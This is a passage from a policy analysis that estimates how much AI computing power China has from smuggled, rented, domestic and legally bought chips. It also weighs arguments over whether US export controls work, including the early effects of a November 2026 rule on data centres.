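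*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from CNAS's figure for 2024, ran its own simulation for 2025, and estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents for the two years. A single case could change this estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion of servers.

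Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but only if most of the unrecorded trade was in restricted AI servers.

The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a model of where AI chips go. Patel, Doug and colleagues (November 2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. The article doesn't give the period or the mix of chips, and outsiders can't check the model without buying it.

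The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each one needs. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, it would run about 1.15 million H100s. Newer chips do more work with the same power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips behind that total needed more than 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would run up to 2.25 million H100 equivalents. The headline figure in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* works out to one kilowatt per chip, but it counts chips of any speed.

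SemiAnalysis backed up its claim in December with trade statistics. Nanos and colleagues found that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, only China records it as trade between Taiwan and China. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis estimated the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

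The public statistics that Nanos and colleagues call "infallible" don't separate smuggled chips from licensed ones. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and licensed H200s pass through the United States on their way to China, so they could also add to the gap between Chinese and Taiwanese records.

The table gives these estimates in H100 equivalents. It converts the two dollar figures using Epoch AI's estimate that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case held about 141,000 H100 equivalents.

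| Estimate | Period | Published figure | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 103,000, by Epoch AI's conversion |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI, from cases and vendors | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 660,000 |
| Epoch AI, from trade data | 2024–2025, through Malaysia only | more than $3 billion | about 170,000 |
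| Nanos and colleagues, from trade data | 2026 | at least $11 billion | about 620,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | up to November 2026 | more than 1.5 gigawatts | 1.15 to 2.25 million |

Epoch AI's main estimate and the trade figure for 2026 add up to about 1.3 million, which falls within the range for 1.5 gigawatts. The estimates are closer than they first appear because the largest one covers most of an extra year. The 2026 trade figure is the least certain part of that sum.

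### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China gets from each source:

| Source | H100 equivalents | Range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

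The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion article, another ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need, and also reached 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the second estimate involved even more guesswork, and the analyst who made it warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

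Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China, roughly a third of the country's computing power. That share is about twice ChinaTalk's, mostly because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of the total. If Epoch AI's smuggling figure replaced ChinaTalk's in the table, smuggled chips would make up 22 percent of the table's total.

Rented capacity is the largest source, and its estimate is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. It relied instead on reports of individual projects, such as a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and added an allowance for undiscovered deals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a similar figure of about one million H100 equivalents for 2026. Before the November rule, the same forecast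 put rented capacity at 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Some of the silicon in chips counted as Chinese comes from Taiwan. Huawei obtained enough dies from TSMC through shell companies to make all of the roughly 650,000 Ascend 910C chips that ChinaTalk counts. IFP's *The H20 Problem* adds that plans for US controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the controls began in December 2024, giving Huawei time to stockpile it. China's own factories may therefore have contributed much less than a third of the total.

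Legal purchases are mainly about 1.5 million H20s, which the table counts as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. But they match about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models.

The legal share could grow quickly. IFP (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule on H200s could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips that Chinese factories could produce that year. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November, partly because Beijing restricts imports. That is less than 2 percent of ChinaTalk's total.

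### The gap with the United States

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk puts the world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents, so these five companies own about five times as much computing power as all of China can use, including smuggled and rented chips. The same five companies own some of the computing power that China rents.

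Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close this gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, because Huawei makes fewer and slower chips. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

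The shortage also affects the size of individual data centres. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China and has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that the campus has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect the campus to remain far behind until at least 2028.

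The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Besides export controls, Ahmed names two other causes: immature Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If distillation had been helping Chinese developers keep up, the earlier, smaller lag understated how much the chip shortage was holding them back.

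Some Chinese developers say the shortage holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company but money never had been. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. This explanation is plausible because larger training runs generally produce models with more knowledge, though a company has reasons to blame a shortage for its weaknesses.

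How much a lag of several months matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, at the centre of the debate over controls. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a country nine months behind could fall further back.

### Military users need far fewer chips

Figures for China as a whole show little about its armed forces. If the controls had stopped 99 percent of the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate, the remaining 6,600 H100 equivalents would still be about 400 times the 16 H100s that a Chinese military laboratory requested in May 2025. According to C4ADS (2026), restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

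Controls can make a small military purchase of chips slower and more expensive, but probably can't prevent it. They have a better chance of limiting the models that army units download from companies such as DeepSeek, because those companies need thousands of chips to train a new model. If the controls delay DeepSeek's next model by six months, they also delay every unit that planned to use it.

### The case that the controls fail

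Critics say Chinese companies can make do with weaker chips. This was largely true for running models until April 2025, because H20s suited that work and China could buy them legally. It was less true for training, where a developer needs nearly seven H20s to match one H100 and has more trouble keeping them all in use.

A related argument is that Chinese developers have learned to train models more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 model shows that chip restrictions don't prevent a skilled team from producing a strong model. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and Patel and colleagues note that American companies benefit from them. An American company with ten times the hardware can use the same method to train a larger model. More efficient training helps China reach a given level of ability sooner, but it doesn't remove the American advantage in hardware.

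Critics also say the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025 and that Nvidia had 55 percent, down from a claimed peak of 95 percent in 2022. TrendForce (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90 percent of the high-end chip market in 2026.

However, a supplier can gain market share because its competitor has left. If Nvidia sells almost nothing, Chinese companies can have 90 percent of the market and still make too few chips. It is also unclear whether easing the controls would reverse the trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that permission to sell H200s did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that Beijing considered requiring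 buyers to include a quota of domestic chips with each H200 order.

The controls cost American companies money. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them, according to Epoch AI. As long as customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them much of what it would have sold to China, so it loses less revenue than its lost Chinese sales suggest. Smuggling also reduces Nvidia's losses, since somebody has to buy the chips before diverting them.

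### The case that they work

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep the controls. The production figures support the first claim, at least until 2028, but they don't show how much of Huawei's weakness comes from the controls on finished chips discussed here. Separate restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory probably matter more for what Huawei can produce, while controls on finished chips determine what Chinese companies can buy instead of Huawei's chips.

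Black-market prices are more direct evidence. Epoch AI lists one case in which chips originally priced at $180 million sold for $230 million, a 28 percent markup, and another in which the price rose from $50 million to $103 million. Buyers wouldn't pay double if they could easily get the same chips legally. ChinaTalk also expects that Nvidia won't repair large clusters of smuggled chips, so buyers may get less for their money.

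The total effect of the controls depends on how many chips China would have without them. In 2023, Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. The same share of 20 million H100 equivalents would be 4 to 5 million. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.8 million are inside China, and that rented chips bring the total to 2.8 million. On this rough comparison, the controls and China's own import limits have kept out more than half the computing power China might have bought, and rentals have made up about a third to a half of the shortfall.

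That comparison probably overstates what the controls achieve. American spending on data centres has grown so fast since 2023 that China's share might have fallen without them, and Chinese companies might have rented chips abroad for other reasons.

The evidence that developers in China do smaller training runs is mixed. Horinger's size suggests that they have less hardware in one place, but they can also use large clusters abroad. ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were useful for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that this delay isn't much of a barrier, which seems right. The chips in a cluster have to exchange data with each other quickly, but the engineers directing them can be thousands of kilometres away. Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas may be a bigger obstacle.

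### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The rule on data centres with Chinese customers targets the largest source in ChinaTalk's breakdown. Suppliers reacted before BIS could decide many licence applications. Nvidia told Dell and Super Micro to hold deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). One cloud executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. Nanos and colleagues report that some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

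AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, the only available measure of the overall effect. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, that money would rent about 240,000 H100s on three-year contracts, nearly a quarter of the capacity that ChinaTalk estimates China rents. But the figure combines cancellations with delays, which may last only weeks. Some of the business may also have nothing to do with China, because the new licence requirement for the five countries applies to many other customers.

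Lost business in Malaysia won't necessarily mean less computing power for China. As Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's computing power. Customers who moved from Johor to Virginia would be a loss to Malaysia, and might be counted in SemiAnalysis's total, but they would have as many chips as before.

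Patel and colleagues opposed cutting off remote access a week before the rule appeared. They argued that renting keeps the profits in American companies and lets the United States monitor Chinese developers and cut them off almost instantly. The monitoring argument is weaker than it sounds, because American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much they rent to Chinese firms, and the government has never finished its rule requiring them to identify foreign customers. The November rule could give officials some of that information through licence applications, even if BIS approves most of them.

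It is too early to judge whether the rule works. SemiAnalysis published its count 15 days after the rule took effect. Data centres that were already over the threshold are still within their 90-day grace period, so many Chinese developers may not yet have lost access to any chips.
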